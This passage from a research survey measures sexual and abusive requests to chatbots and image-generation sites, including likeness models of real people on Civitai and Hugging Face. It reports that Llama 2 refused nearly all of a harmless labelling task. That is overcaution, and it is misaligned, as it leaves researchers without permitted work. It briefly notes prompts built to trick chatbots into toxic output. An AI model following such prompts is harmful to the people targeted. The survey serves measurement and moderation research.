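NSFW images have a modest advantage, except in comments, where they do slightly worse. The difference in tips is a fifth of one unit of currency per image, which is little incentive, though attention may motivate people more than tips do. Follower counts may also explain part of the advantage. Wei and colleagues found that creators of NSFW images tended to have more followers, which brings more views whatever the image shows, but they didn't adjust for this when they compared the images.

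Even if the content entirely explains the advantage, this shows only what viewers liked up to the end of 2023, not that their approval changed what creators made. To test that, researchers would need to follow the same creators before and after a change in the site's rewards or rankings.

Image counts from June to December 2024 also show no sign of the acceleration that Wagner and Cetinic attribute to a self-reinforcing loop. Over those six months, PG images and images above PG grew at almost the same rate, by 86% and 87%. A loop may have operated earlier and then reached its limit.

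Changes in how Civitai rated images could also have changed the share, because the site assigned every label in the series. Running a single detector over a random sample from each month would test this. Wagner and Cetinic drew a sample of about 40,000 images across the months, but used it to estimate the age and sex of the people shown.

The public counts rule out a net loss of harmless posts, but they could reflect changing tastes, users sorting themselves between services, rewards, or some mix of the three.

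### From posted pictures back to requests

Because people choose which pictures to post, the explicit share of posted pictures can be well above or below the explicit share of generated ones. Suppose 80% of posted pictures are explicit, so explicit pictures outnumber others 4 to 1. If people are twice as likely to post an explicit picture as another kind, the ratio among generated pictures is only 2 to 1, and 67% of them are explicit. If people are half as likely to post an explicit picture, the ratio is 8 to 1, and 89% are explicit.

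The rise from 52% to 79% could have occurred with no change in what people generated if they had become 3.6 times as likely to post explicit pictures, relative to other pictures. Such a large shift in posting habits seems unlikely in nine months, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise.

Many posted pictures are also advertisements. Of the 4.9 million Civitai images in the filtered version of *ImageGem*, 35% came from people demonstrating adapters they had uploaded. These images are better evidence of what uploaders thought would attract downloads than of ordinary use.

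Nor does an explicit picture always come from an explicit request. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded base models on Civitai the single word "woman" and then the single word "man", with identical settings. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. This was a small test, but it shows that someone who asks one of these models for a woman may get a naked one without having asked for nudity. (The user did choose the model, of course, and some people may have chosen it for that reason.)

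Wei and colleagues' figures support this. In their data, 88% of the NSFW images came from models that Civitai had not labelled NSFW, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompts for only 42% of those images. So about half of all the NSFW images came from a model without that label and had no flagged prompt, though some may have had no recorded prompt at all.

This is why estimates for the same site and nearly the same period can differ so much. The table compares these estimates with those for two other services. The 53% figure comes from adding up Wagner and Cetinic's monthly counts to the end of 2023.

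| Platform and period | Unit | What counts as NSFW | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai, to mid-December 2023 | Images | Has a tag with an NSFW theme, including revealing clothes | 72% |
| Civitai, to the end of 2023 | Images | Rated above PG by the site | 53% |
| Civitai, to mid-December 2023 | Prompts | Flagged by OpenAI's tool | 27% |
| Stable Diffusion server, August 2022 | Prompts | Hand labels, scaled up | About 4.5% |
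| Stable Diffusion server, August 2022 | Prompts | Flagged by OpenAI's tool | At most 0.7% |
| Midjourney, collection published in 2023 | Prompts | Flagged by OpenAI's tool | At most 0.9% |

The last two rows are upper limits calculated from average scores. Wei and colleagues ran OpenAI's tool on about 1.5 million prompts from each of the three services. The tool scores each prompt from 0 to 1 and flags those above 0.53. The average score was 0.286 on Civitai, 0.007 on Midjourney (a commercial image generator) and 0.005 on the Stable Diffusion server. Flagged Midjourney prompts averaged 0.815, so if more than about 0.9% of Midjourney prompts had been flagged, they alone would have raised the service's average above 0.007, even allowing for rounding.

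The tool therefore flagged prompts on Civitai about 30 times as often as on Midjourney, or more. This ratio is more reliable than the percentages because the same tool produced both figures. On the Stable Diffusion server, the tool flagged less than a sixth as many prompts as the hand labels imply, so it either missed most NSFW prompts or had a much higher threshold than the annotators did. *ImageGem* suggests that other text classifiers also miss a lot. It excluded images whose prompts scored above 0.2 on a toxicity classifier, which removed 13% of them. In roughly the same period, Civitai rated 77% of all its images above PG. Civitai's own filter also affected the *ImageGem* sample, and therefore the 13% figure, but such a wide gap is hard to explain unless many explicit images have prompts that a text classifier scores as harmless.

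The Midjourney figure comes from outside researchers and a public collection, not from the company's logs. If the collection contains only prompts that produced a picture, it leaves out prompts the service refused. A low rate would then partly reflect how well the filter worked, and only a log of refused prompts could show how often people had tried to make sexual images.

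## How often do people ask chatbots for sexual or abusive text?

Chatbot logs can include requests that the chatbot refused, so they come closer to recording demand than collections of finished pictures do. In two large public logs from 2023 and 2024, OpenAI's moderation tool labeled roughly 5% of user turns and 3% of conversations as sexual. OpenAI and Anthropic report far lower figures for their own services. OpenAI says games and role-play of every kind make up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages, and Anthropic says romantic or sexual role-play makes up under 0.1% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Much of the gap could come from differences in the users studied and the counting methods.

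### What WildChat's 10.46% includes

Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity detectors on *WildChat*, their log of free and anonymous chatbot use, and 10.46% of user turns were flagged by at least one of them. One detector, Detoxify, looks for rudeness, obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on identity, so a swear word can be enough to trigger it. The other, OpenAI's tool, flagged 6.05% of user turns. Of all the turns OpenAI's tool flagged, 88.51% had its sexual label. If that label was equally common among the flagged user turns, about 5.4% of user turns were sexual, roughly half the share flagged as toxic.

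Counting a turn when either detector flags it raises sensitivity, because each detector catches some toxic turns that the other misses. It also lets in the false alarms of both. Suppose 500 of 10,000 turns are toxic, and each detector independently catches 60% of the toxic turns and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones:

| Rule | Toxic turns flagged | Harmless turns flagged | Share of all turns flagged |
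|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 300 | 190 | 4.9% |
| Either detector | 420 | 376 | 8.0% |
| Both detectors | 180 | 4 | 1.8% |

If a turn counts as toxic when either detector flags it, the two together catch 84% of the toxic turns, because each misses 40% and both miss only 16% (40% of 40%). But false alarms nearly double, and 8% of turns are flagged when 5% are toxic. Requiring both detectors to agree removes almost all the false alarms but misses most of the toxic turns. Real detectors are not independent, because both tend to catch the blatant cases, so adding a second one usually helps less than this example suggests.

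Yan and colleagues report that *WildChat* counted a turn as toxic when its Detoxify score exceeded 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold this low catches more toxic turns but also flags more harmless ones.

### What the moderation tool missed

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations held between April and August 2023 on a free website where visitors could talk to 25 language models without registering. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at least one message as unsafe, from either the user or the chatbot, in 5.4% of conversations. It applied the sexual label in 3.4% of all conversations, harassment in 2.1%, violence in 0.9% and hate in 0.4%, and one conversation could have several labels.

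The researchers expected the true figures to be higher, because they had found many harmful conversations that the tool did not flag. To test other detectors, they picked 110 messages that the tool had not flagged, including 25 harmless ones, and labelled them by hand. OpenAI's next version of the tool scored 0.36 on a measure that combines the share of harmful messages a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct (1 is perfect). GPT-4 scored 0.71. Because the test used only messages that the older version had not flagged, the newer version's score doesn't show how well it detects harmful text in general. Llama 2, a model from Meta, scored zero because it refused to do nearly all of the labelling.

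For *ToxicChat* (2023), four researchers labelled similar messages, which people had sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, and found 7.22% toxic. OpenAI's tool had flagged 3.08% of user turns in the small sample of *LMSYS-Chat-1M* that Zhao and colleagues tested. Different definitions must explain some of the gap, but the tool probably also missed cases. *ToxicChat* also describes messages that contain mostly harmless text but try to trick a chatbot into writing something toxic. The researchers suspected that detectors would struggle to catch these.

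### Requests to open-weight models

Several models on the *LMSYS-Chat-1M* website were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. The counts that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues give for seven models allow a comparison:

| Model | Open-weight? | Conversations | With flagged user text | With a flagged reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | Yes | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Alpaca-13B | Yes | 62,469 | 4.9% | 3.4% |
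| Vicuna-33B | Yes | 31,111 | 22.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | Yes | 29,971 | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | No | 7,578 | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | No | 7,304 | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude 2 | No | 2,241 | 3.5% | 0.8% |

Apart from Vicuna-33B, the open-weight models did not attract more flagged requests than the closed ones. This is partly because one of the website's modes paired visitors with two random models and hid their names. The models differed much more in how often they produced flagged text themselves. Vicuna-13B did so in nearly as many conversations as users did, while Llama 2, also open-weight, hardly ever did.

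Vicuna-33B handled 3% of the site's conversations, but its flagged replies account for at least 18% of all the conversations with a sexual label. People who wanted erotic role-play may have discovered that it would cooperate and kept returning to it. Or a few users may have sent similar prompts thousands of times. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted, and their counts by model include duplicates. The released rows contain no user identifier, so nobody outside the project can easily tell which explanation is right. Without Vicuna-33B, the share of conversations with a sexual label in the whole dataset would fall from 3.4% to 2.9% or less.

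All of this happened on a hosted website. People who want unrestricted role-play have good reason to run an open-weight model at home, where no company or researcher logs the conversation.

### Conversations that people chose to share

Yan and colleagues collected conversations from April 2023 to October 2025 that users had made public through a link, and released them in December 2025. Users had written something toxic in 6.8% of the conversations according to OpenAI's tool, and in 9.7% according to Detoxify. The rates for single chatbots depend on whether the chatbot's replies count too:

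| Chatbot | User text flagged: OpenAI's tool | User text flagged: Detoxify | Either side flagged: OpenAI's tool | Either side flagged: Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 10.7% | 10.2% | 11.6% |
| Gemini | 7.9% | 10.1% | 10.3% | 10.6% |
| Grok | 7.1% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 12.9% |
| Claude | 6.1% | 10.2% | 7.7% | 11.1% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 3.9% |

Yan and colleagues report that Perplexity, a search-oriented chatbot, had the lowest share of toxic conversations, at 3% to 4%, and that Grok generally had the highest, at 11% to 13%. These figures count the chatbots' replies as well as users' messages. In user text alone, Grok's rate is about the same as ChatGPT's and Gemini's, and slightly lower when measured with OpenAI's tool, so the 11% to 13% is a misleading measure of what people ask for. Perplexity's users do send toxic text less often than users of the other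 chatbots, probably because most of them are looking something up.

None of these rates is specific to sexual text, and some flagged text isn't a request. Yan and colleagues read conversations by hand and found that some users had pasted in an article or message without any instruction. A detector would flag a nasty message whether the user wrote it or wanted help answering it.

A conversation could enter this collection only if its user had created a public link and the researchers could find that link in material saved by the Internet Archive. Yan and colleagues assume that people create such links for conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. A private erotic role-play is unlikely to meet either condition, while a chatbot's shocking answer to a provocative question may easily meet both. The collection could therefore understate ordinary sexual use and overstate how often people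 try to provoke a chatbot.

*sharetrawl* (2026) extends the collection to 244,484 conversations with nine chatbots, 43% of them from 2026. A cheap language model read each conversation and passed anything suspicious to a stronger one, which judged 6.15% of all those scored to be harmful. This rate is hardly comparable to the earlier 6.8%, despite being close to it. The stronger model gave a misinformation label to 84% of the conversations it flagged and a sexual label to only 13%, or 0.8% of all those scored. It applied the sexual label only to conversations it considered harmful, so these figures may leave out much harmless erotica.

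The maintainer also tested the cheap model's filtering by sending 2,000 items it had rejected to the stronger model, which flagged one. The cheap model therefore discards very little that the stronger one would have flagged. No human checked the labels, so it is unknown whether the stronger model's judgements are right.

### What the companies report

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenAI's own traffic. The study sampled one user message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and used a language model to sort the messages into 24 categories. Games and role-play made up 0.4% of the messages, and relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. People sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 0.4% would be about ten million messages of games and role-play daily.

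But no category covers sexual content. An erotic story would count as fiction, the least common of the study's five kinds of writing. A flirtatious exchange could be classified under role-play, relationships or chitchat. The 0.4% therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on sexual use.

Romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1% of conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures reported in Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025). Companionship and role-play together made up 0.5% of conversations, and 2.9% of interactions were "affective". Anthropic defines affective conversations as personal exchanges that people begin out of emotional or psychological need, such as for advice, counselling, companionship or sexual role-play. A simple request for an explicit short story might not meet that definition.

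The companies' 2026 updates don't provide a newer figure for sexual text. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 but sorts them only by broad topic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of a million conversations sought guidance, on topics ranging from job offers to talking to a crush.

| Source and period | Unit | What was counted | Share |
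|---|---|---|---|
| *WildChat*, April 2023 to May 2024 | User turns | Sexual label from OpenAI's tool | About 5.4% |
| *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, April to August 2023 | Conversations | Any message with that label | 3.4% |
| *sharetrawl*, 2022 to September 2026 | Conversations | Harmful and sexual, as judged by a language model | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT, May 2024 to June 2025 | Messages, one per conversation | Games and role-play of any kind | 0.4% |
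| Claude, figures published June 2025 | Conversations | Romantic or sexual role-play | Under 0.1% |

### Why the public logs and company figures differ

The first difference is who the users are. *WildChat* and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* attracted people who wanted free access without an account, and some came to test what the models would refuse. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by July 2025, and most wanted practical advice, information or help with writing.

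People who mainly want romance or role-play may also choose a service built for it, so they would not appear in either kind of data. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined chatbots on Character.AI, a site where users create characters and talk to them. Most of the character descriptions were openly intimate or hinted at intimacy, and only 5% of those in the paper's set of popular characters described a non-intimate relationship. These figures are shares of characters, not conversations, and one of the non-intimate characters, an awkward family, had more than 35 million interactions.

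*Me and My Bot* (2026) seems to suggest that sexual use is less common. In Reddit communities about AI companions, sexual or erotic role-play was the main subject of fewer than 8% of the posts about relationships with chatbots, while companionship and romance were each the main subject of about six times as many. However, some of these communities forbid explicit posts, and people may not want to discuss their sexual use with strangers. The paper therefore limits its conclusion to what people post about.

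The counts also depend on what each service permits. Claude's training discourages sexual role-play, so an attempt may end after one refusal, while a model that allows it can continue the same scene for fifty turns. People who expect a refusal may not try at all.

Excluding data before the analysis lowers the company figures further. Chatterji and colleagues left out banned and deactivated accounts, deleted conversations, logged-out users, people who gave their age as under 18, and anyone who had opted out of training on their messages. They had privacy reasons for some of these exclusions, but one would expect to find abusive requests in banned accounts and deleted conversations. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues deliberately kept unsafe conversations. As an invented example, suppose the excluded accounts sent 1% of all messages and half of those were sexual role-play. Including them would raise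 a measured rate from 0.4% to about 0.9%.

Finally, the unit of counting alone can produce a large gap. If 10 of 1,000 conversations are role-plays with 50 user messages each, and the other 990 have three each, role-play makes up 14% of the messages but 1% of the conversations. *WildChat* counts turns, which would give 14%. OpenAI's researchers drew one message from each conversation, which would give about 1%. They weighted their sample to match each day's total number of messages, but that doesn't correct for long conversations.

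Counting by conversation instead of by message can also raise the rate, if one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation. In the shared conversations that Yan and colleagues collected, OpenAI's tool flagged 2.9% of user messages but 6.8% of conversations.

Nobody yet knows how much each of these differences contributes, but the effect of the categories can be tested. Chatterji and colleagues also ran their classifier on 100,000 public *WildChat* messages and released the labels. If role-play is much more common in those messages than on ChatGPT, the categories can't be the reason, and the remaining explanations are the users, the rules, the exclusions and the sampling.

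### Erotic fiction and requests about real people

None of these logs or company studies reports how often people ask for sexual text about real, named people. A tool with a single sexual category would give the same label to a request for an explicit scene between two invented pirates and a request for the same scene about a colleague, identified by her full name. Yet the scene about the colleague could humiliate her if the user circulated it.

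Combinations of labels only hint at how often people ask for sexual text about real people. Based on the totals in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, at least 708 conversations (0.07% of the dataset) must have had both a sexual and a harassment label. But a user who insults the chatbot during a sexual scene could get both labels without mentioning any real person. The defamation (4,057 conversations) and privacy (2,253) categories in *sharetrawl* are more relevant, but they include false claims about public figures and other matters unrelated to sex. The published counts don't show how many of those conversations were also sexual.

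Privacy protection makes the gap hard to fill afterwards. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tried to remove conversations containing personally identifiable information, Yan and colleagues replaced or deleted names, and OpenAI strips identifying details before its classifier reads a message. Each step protects people, including the colleague in the example, but it also removes the detail that distinguishes her case from the pirates. (Public image requests to Grok are easier to study, because the photograph of the person is often part of the record.)

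A company could count requests for sexual text about identifiable people before removing the names, and publish only the total. Anthropic began a pilot in February 2026 that might allow this. It involves outside groups, including a laboratory at the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The groups write a fixed set of questions, and Claude answers them about each conversation in a sample. One of the questions could be whether the user made such a request.

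## How much of the activity on model-sharing sites is about copying real people?

The catalogues of model-sharing sites often show whether a model depicts a real person, because uploaders usually name the person. Chatbot logs rarely show whether a request was about a real person. Models of real people's likenesses made up about 15% of the models on Civitai at the end of 2023, and about 15% of its adapters in January 2025. They made up a much smaller share of downloads, about 6.5% in the earlier data. Hugging Face had far fewer of these models. Hardly any likeness models had a tag such as "nude", but that is weak evidence of innocent use, since Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid the word.

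### Counting likeness models on Civitai

Hawkins and colleagues used the tag "Celebrity" to count models on Civitai that copy real people. Uploaders choose tags to help others find their models, and by December 2024 they had put this one on 34,439 models. The researchers checked an initial set and found that nearly all were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, so they treated every model with the tag as a likeness model. People had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022, an average of 433 downloads each.

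Wagner and Cetinic used the "person of interest" flag in Civitai's data instead. In January 2025, 33,804 of the site's 221,304 adapters (15.27%) had this flag. The two totals are within 2% of each other, which suggests that both are roughly correct. But they may not cover the same models. Someone who uploads an adapter of an ex-girlfriend is unlikely to tag her as a celebrity, and the tag also covers models that aren't adapters. Matching the two lists would show how many models appear on only one.

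For an earlier baseline, Wei and colleagues collected 87,042 models shared up to mid-December 2023. They report that 23.54% were deepfakes, but this figure depends on a broad group of tags that includes "realism", which describes a style rather than a person. Using Civitai's own real-person flag, they counted 13,516 likeness models, or 15.53%, which is the figure to compare with the later 15.27%. (Their total includes base models, but these were only 8% of it.) The number of likeness models grew two and a half times in 13 months, while their share of the site barely changed.

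### What the hand-labelled sample covers

Hawkins and colleagues also labelled 15,349 models by hand on Civitai and Hugging Face. They searched for models whose titles mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, an open image generator that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They removed the developers' own base models, and any model with fewer than 250 lifetime downloads on Civitai or 10 monthly downloads on Hugging Face. On Civitai they kept only adapters.

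A model counted as a likeness model if its title or description pointed to an identifiable person, by name or through a film or television role. It counted as sexual if its title contained a sexual term or the model depicted someone who had appeared in pornography. A model could be in both categories.

| Model family and site | Models labelled | Likeness | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 (0.28%) | 178 (4.6%) |
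| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 (11%) | 233 (3.3%) |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 (14.5%) | 44 (3.4%) |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) | 164 (5.3%) |

The sample contains 1,884 likeness adapters from Civitai, about a twentieth of the number tagged "Celebrity". The download threshold must have removed many of the rest. The 100 most downloaded celebrity models averaged about 14,300 downloads each. These raise the overall average to 433, so a typical celebrity model probably had fewer downloads than that.

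The title search also missed adapters for base models with other names, which matters particularly for sexual content. In the eight-site study by Wang and colleagues, more than half of the models advertised for prohibited uses were built on two model families whose names include neither "Stable Diffusion" nor "Flux". The 35% figure therefore applies to fairly popular adapters with "Flux" in the title, not to Civitai as a whole.

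### Why uploads and downloads disagree

Upload counts and download counts give different results for Civitai. The first row below comes from multiplying Wei and colleagues' average downloads per model by the number of models in each category. The other rows come from Hawkins and colleagues' hand-labelled sample.

| Civitai models | Likeness: share of models | Likeness: share of downloads | Sexual: share of models | Sexual: share of downloads |
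|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, to mid-December 2023 | 15.5% | 6.5% | 8.7% | 24% |
| Stable Diffusion adapters, to December 2024 | 11% | 8.5% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Flux adapters, to December 2024 | 35% | 21% | 5.3% | 12% |

Likeness models make up a smaller share of downloads than of uploads in every row. This is probably mainly because a likeness adapter is useful only to people who want to depict a specific person, while one sexual adapter can serve everyone who wants a certain pose or body type.

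Counting uploads can greatly overstate interest in likenesses and understate interest in sexual content. Suppose 1,000 people each want a likeness adapter, with their interest spread evenly over 100 celebrities, and another 1,000 want a sexual adapter. If the site has one adapter per celebrity and five sexual adapters that satisfy the whole second group, about 95% of uploads are likenesses. But if each person downloads one adapter, each group accounts for half the downloads.

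The most popular adapters on Civitai fit this explanation. Wagner and Cetinic list the 30 with the most downloads in January 2025. None is named after a real person, but several are for drawing genitals, breasts or sexual positions.

Uploaders also keep making likeness models that few people download. Money can't be much of a reason, since Hawkins and colleagues found that all the celebrity models together had received about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents per model. A few accounts made many of these models, so the number of uploads partly reflects the habits of a small group.

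Sexual adapters for Stable Diffusion are an exception, because their shares of uploads and downloads are almost equal. This may be because people who wanted sexual pictures from Stable Diffusion could download a complete base model that could already generate them. The hand-labelled Civitai sample excludes base models, which Wei and colleagues' data include.

The "sexual" label for Flux also includes many likenesses of real people. Across the two sites, 130 of the 208 Flux models with this label were likenesses of women who had appeared in pornography, and none of the 130 had an explicitly sexual term in its title. Hugging Face had only 44 sexual Flux models, so at least 86 of the 130 must have been on Civitai, where they made up more than half of the 164 in the table. If they were downloaded as often as the average likeness adapter (665 times), the remaining sexual adapters averaged at least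 4,700 downloads, and the gap between ordinary sexual adapters and likeness adapters would be even wider than the table shows.

Download counts are also biased, because older models have had more time to be downloaded. Likeness adapters made up a growing share of new Flux adapters during late 2024, so they were newer on average than the others, which may explain part of their low share of downloads. Comparing downloads in each model's first 30 days would correct for this.

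A third measure is the share of posted pictures that were made with likeness models. In Wei and colleagues' data, this was 5.5% on Civitai, close to the models' 6.5% share of downloads. Models that the site had labelled NSFW produced 9.5% of the pictures. Civitai barred users from posting suggestive pictures of real people, so likeness models may account for a larger share of all the pictures users generated.

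None of these measures is a count of users. One collector can download hundreds of likeness models, so the 14.9 million downloads could come from far fewer users.

### The rise to 44% of new Flux adapters

Likenesses of real people made up a steadily growing share of the Flux adapters uploaded to Civitai after the model's release in August 2024, reaching 44.3% in December. Hawkins and colleagues also found that uploads of celebrity models of all kinds jumped that August, and that nearly 2,400 new ones appeared in December. They conclude that Flux was a turning point because it produced better pictures and was cheap to adapt.

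Between mid-December 2023 and January 2025, Civitai's catalogue grew by about 144,000 models. The number with the real-person flag grew by about 20,000, which is 14% of the increase and slightly below the share a year earlier. This suggests that the rise of likenesses among new Flux adapters did not extend to the site as a whole.

The most likely reason is that people who made likenesses switched to Flux because it was good at realistic pictures, while others kept using the older model families. Nearly a third of all models on Civitai had the tag "anime", and their makers had less to gain from realism. Flux may still have increased the total number of likeness models, since the makers who switched might have uploaded fewer if they had stayed with Stable Diffusion. Monthly uploads of likeness models for each base model would show how many of the Flux uploads were additional and how many replaced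 uploads for older models.

The December figure may also be less stable than the earlier ones. If it covers only the labelled sample, an adapter uploaded that month had to reach 250 downloads within weeks to be included. Adapters of currently famous people might reach that threshold more easily than adapters for obscure styles.

### Civitai and Hugging Face

Among Stable Diffusion models, likenesses of real people were about 40 times as common on Civitai (11%) as on Hugging Face (0.28%). Among Flux models, they were only about two and a half times as common. A single figure for all model-sharing sites would hide these differences.

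Some of the gap comes from how the study sampled the two sites. The Civitai sample contains only adapters, while the Hugging Face sample also includes complete models, which people rarely need to depict one person. The sites also serve different users, and only Civitai is built around posting and rating pictures.

Hugging Face's stricter rules on consent may matter too. But Hawkins and colleagues found 197 likeness models on Hugging Face, and no model page they examined mentioned consent. They infer that the site mostly acted after complaints.

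Hugging Face looks less marginal when measured by downloads than by number of models. Its 186 Flux likeness models had 75,632 downloads in a single month. The 1,085 on Civitai had 721,705 in the roughly five months after Flux came out, or about 144,000 a month. Hugging Face had about a sixth as many of these models but perhaps half as many monthly downloads. The comparison is rough because Civitai's latest month was probably above its average. The balance has also changed since then, because users moved some of the models to Hugging Face after Civitai's 2025 ban.

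### From a likeness to an intimate image

Since the catalogue can't show whether anyone used a likeness model for NCII, Hawkins and colleagues looked for hints in the tags on the 34,439 celebrity models:

| Tag | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "sexy" | 4,998 | 14.5% |
| A tag for performers in pornography | 2,975 | 8.6% |
| "nude" | 77 | 0.2% |
| "nsfw" | 46 | 0.1% |

Neither the 0.2% nor the 14.5% shows whether NCII was a marginal or a common use.

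Under Civitai's rules at the time, tagging a model "nude" would have revealed a breach, but uploading the same file with a portrait and a name would not. The count of "nude" tags would therefore be close to zero whether few or most uploaders had sexual pictures in mind. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders disguised the purpose of their models because of these rules.

"Sexy" is a poor indicator for a different reason. Uploaders apply it to many kinds of models. Wagner and Cetinic found it on 21% of all Civitai models tagged "woman", most of which presumably depict no one in particular. It was less common among celebrity models, at 14.5%. Popular tags may also help a model get noticed, so an uploader might add "sexy" to attract visitors without having trained the model on anything sexual.

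The tag for performers in pornography is stronger evidence of a sexual purpose, because the public knows these people mainly for sexual material. It still isn't evidence of consent, because agreeing to make a film doesn't mean agreeing to appear in whatever a stranger generates.

Wei and colleagues' broader tag groups give a similar result. About 29% of the models in their deepfake group also had an NSFW tag, compared with 13% of the other models. These tags don't measure how often people used the models to make sexual pictures, and the deepfake group includes realistic models of invented people.

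Pictures posted on the site are more direct evidence. Wei and colleagues grouped the people depicted by likeness models by occupation. In the ten largest groups, Civitai had labelled about 10% of the pictures made with these models NSFW. In about the same period, 53% of all images were rated above PG, though the NSFW label may have had a higher threshold. People posted the NSFW pictures despite the site's rules, so the share among pictures they kept private was probably higher.

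Descriptions can also be misleading. Some uploaders wrote that they had trained a likeness model on explicit photographs, which is good evidence of what that model is for. But others mentioned pornography only to ask people not to make any, and a simple word count doesn't distinguish those requests from advertisements.

Moderators face the same difficulty as researchers. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes that sites still rely heavily on uploaders' descriptions, tags and sample pictures to review adapters. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to find adapters for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), surveyed 63,288 image adapters on one large site. Only 21% contained a detailed record of their training. Another 45% came from software that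 stored little more than the base model, the length of training and one activating word.

The captions from a model's training pictures, where the file contains them, could be better evidence than its tags, because uploaders write tags for an audience and may forget that the captions are there. Wagner and Cetinic extracted captions from some of Civitai's 40,000 most downloaded models, and about half of the models with readable captions had at least one sexual term. They don't give a separate figure for likeness models, and calculating one would be one of the more useful next steps.

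Cui and colleagues followed an anonymous request board whose members shared fine-tuned models for sexual images, most of which depicted celebrities. This is evidence that people use shared models for NCII, but it doesn't show how often they do, because the researchers studied a board devoted to NCII rather than a sample of everyone who had downloaded a likeness model.

Whoever uploaded a likeness model meant it to reproduce a real person, and Hawkins and colleagues found no sign that the person had agreed in the cases they examined. The catalogue shows very little about what downloaders wanted, which could have been a sexual picture, a joke, fan art or a fake advertisement. Ghosh and colleagues studied Civitai's request board partly because people state what they want in a request, while an upload shows only what someone chose to offer.

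### Why a later study found only 935

Wang and colleagues' eight-site study seems to tell a different story. Of the 23,947 models they found advertised for prohibited uses by the end of May 2026, only 935 (3.9%) were for likenesses of real people. Models could be in several categories:

| Advertised use | Share of the 23,947 models |
|---|---|
| Sex and nudity | 75.74% |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 37.85% |
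| Violence, gore and horror | 3.91% |
| Likeness of a real person | 3.9% |

The count of 935 on eight sites is far lower than the 34,000 on one site at the end of 2024 because the two studies searched for different things. Hawkins and colleagues collected every model with a particular tag. Wang and colleagues searched for keywords about prohibited uses and kept only models whose pages clearly advertised such a use. A page with an actor's name and a harmless portrait might match none of those keywords.

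GPT-5, which sorted the models, also missed some real people's names, especially aliases and altered spellings, but this can't explain much of the gap. Even if it had missed half of the likeness models it saw, the correct count would still be under 2,000. Most of the 34,000 must have been missing before the sorting began, either because the keywords didn't find them or because Civitai had removed them after its 2025 ban. The published counts don't separate these two causes. Wang and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound, and that bound is very low for likenesses.

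The 75.74% is also a share of only the models found by keyword search, and sexual models are easy to find that way because many uploaders label them openly. The figure therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of all harmful models are sexual.

To test whether the advertising was accurate, the researchers generated pictures with 170 of the advertised models and 18 ordinary base models, and had another AI model score how harmful the pictures were from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07. The advertised models averaged 3.42 on prompts that matched their advertised use, or 3.49 with the activating words their makers recommended. The advertising was therefore accurate on average, but the difference was modest because the base models could already produce much of this material.

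Wang and colleagues' download figures are harder to interpret. They report an average of 8,801 downloads per model, about 20 times the average for celebrity models in Hawkins and colleagues' data. But counting versions and copies separately inflates the average if several entries repeat the same download total. Suppose one model has a million downloads and ten versions, and another has 1,000 downloads and one version. The average is 500,500 downloads per model. If each version is listed with its model's full total, the average per entry is about 909,000, because the first model counts ten times.

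An archive site that mirrors models from elsewhere probably copied its download totals from the original pages. Its entries average 23,023 downloads, compared with 1,549 on Civitai, and account for 92% of all the downloads in the study. The archive mostly links to files stored on other sites, so it is unlikely to have served that many downloads itself. Without its entries, the study's average falls from 8,801 to about 1,130.

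## What do people ask others to make for them?

On Civitai's paid request board, about 48% of requests were for NSFW content, 6.7% asked for a real person's likeness, and 0.5% openly asked for both. Most requests on boards devoted to sexual fakes are for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but those boards exist for that purpose, so their figures are weak evidence about AI users in general.

A request is better evidence of demand than an upload or a seller's listing, which may reflect only a guess at what others want. In *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman found 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, a mainstream site for hiring freelancers, in November 2025. Of these, 83% advertised features that could produce deepfakes, such as face swapping, and 21% offered to train a custom model. But only 44.5% had ever made a sale, partly because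 most of the sellers were new. A count of listings would therefore include more than 300 offers that nobody had yet bought.

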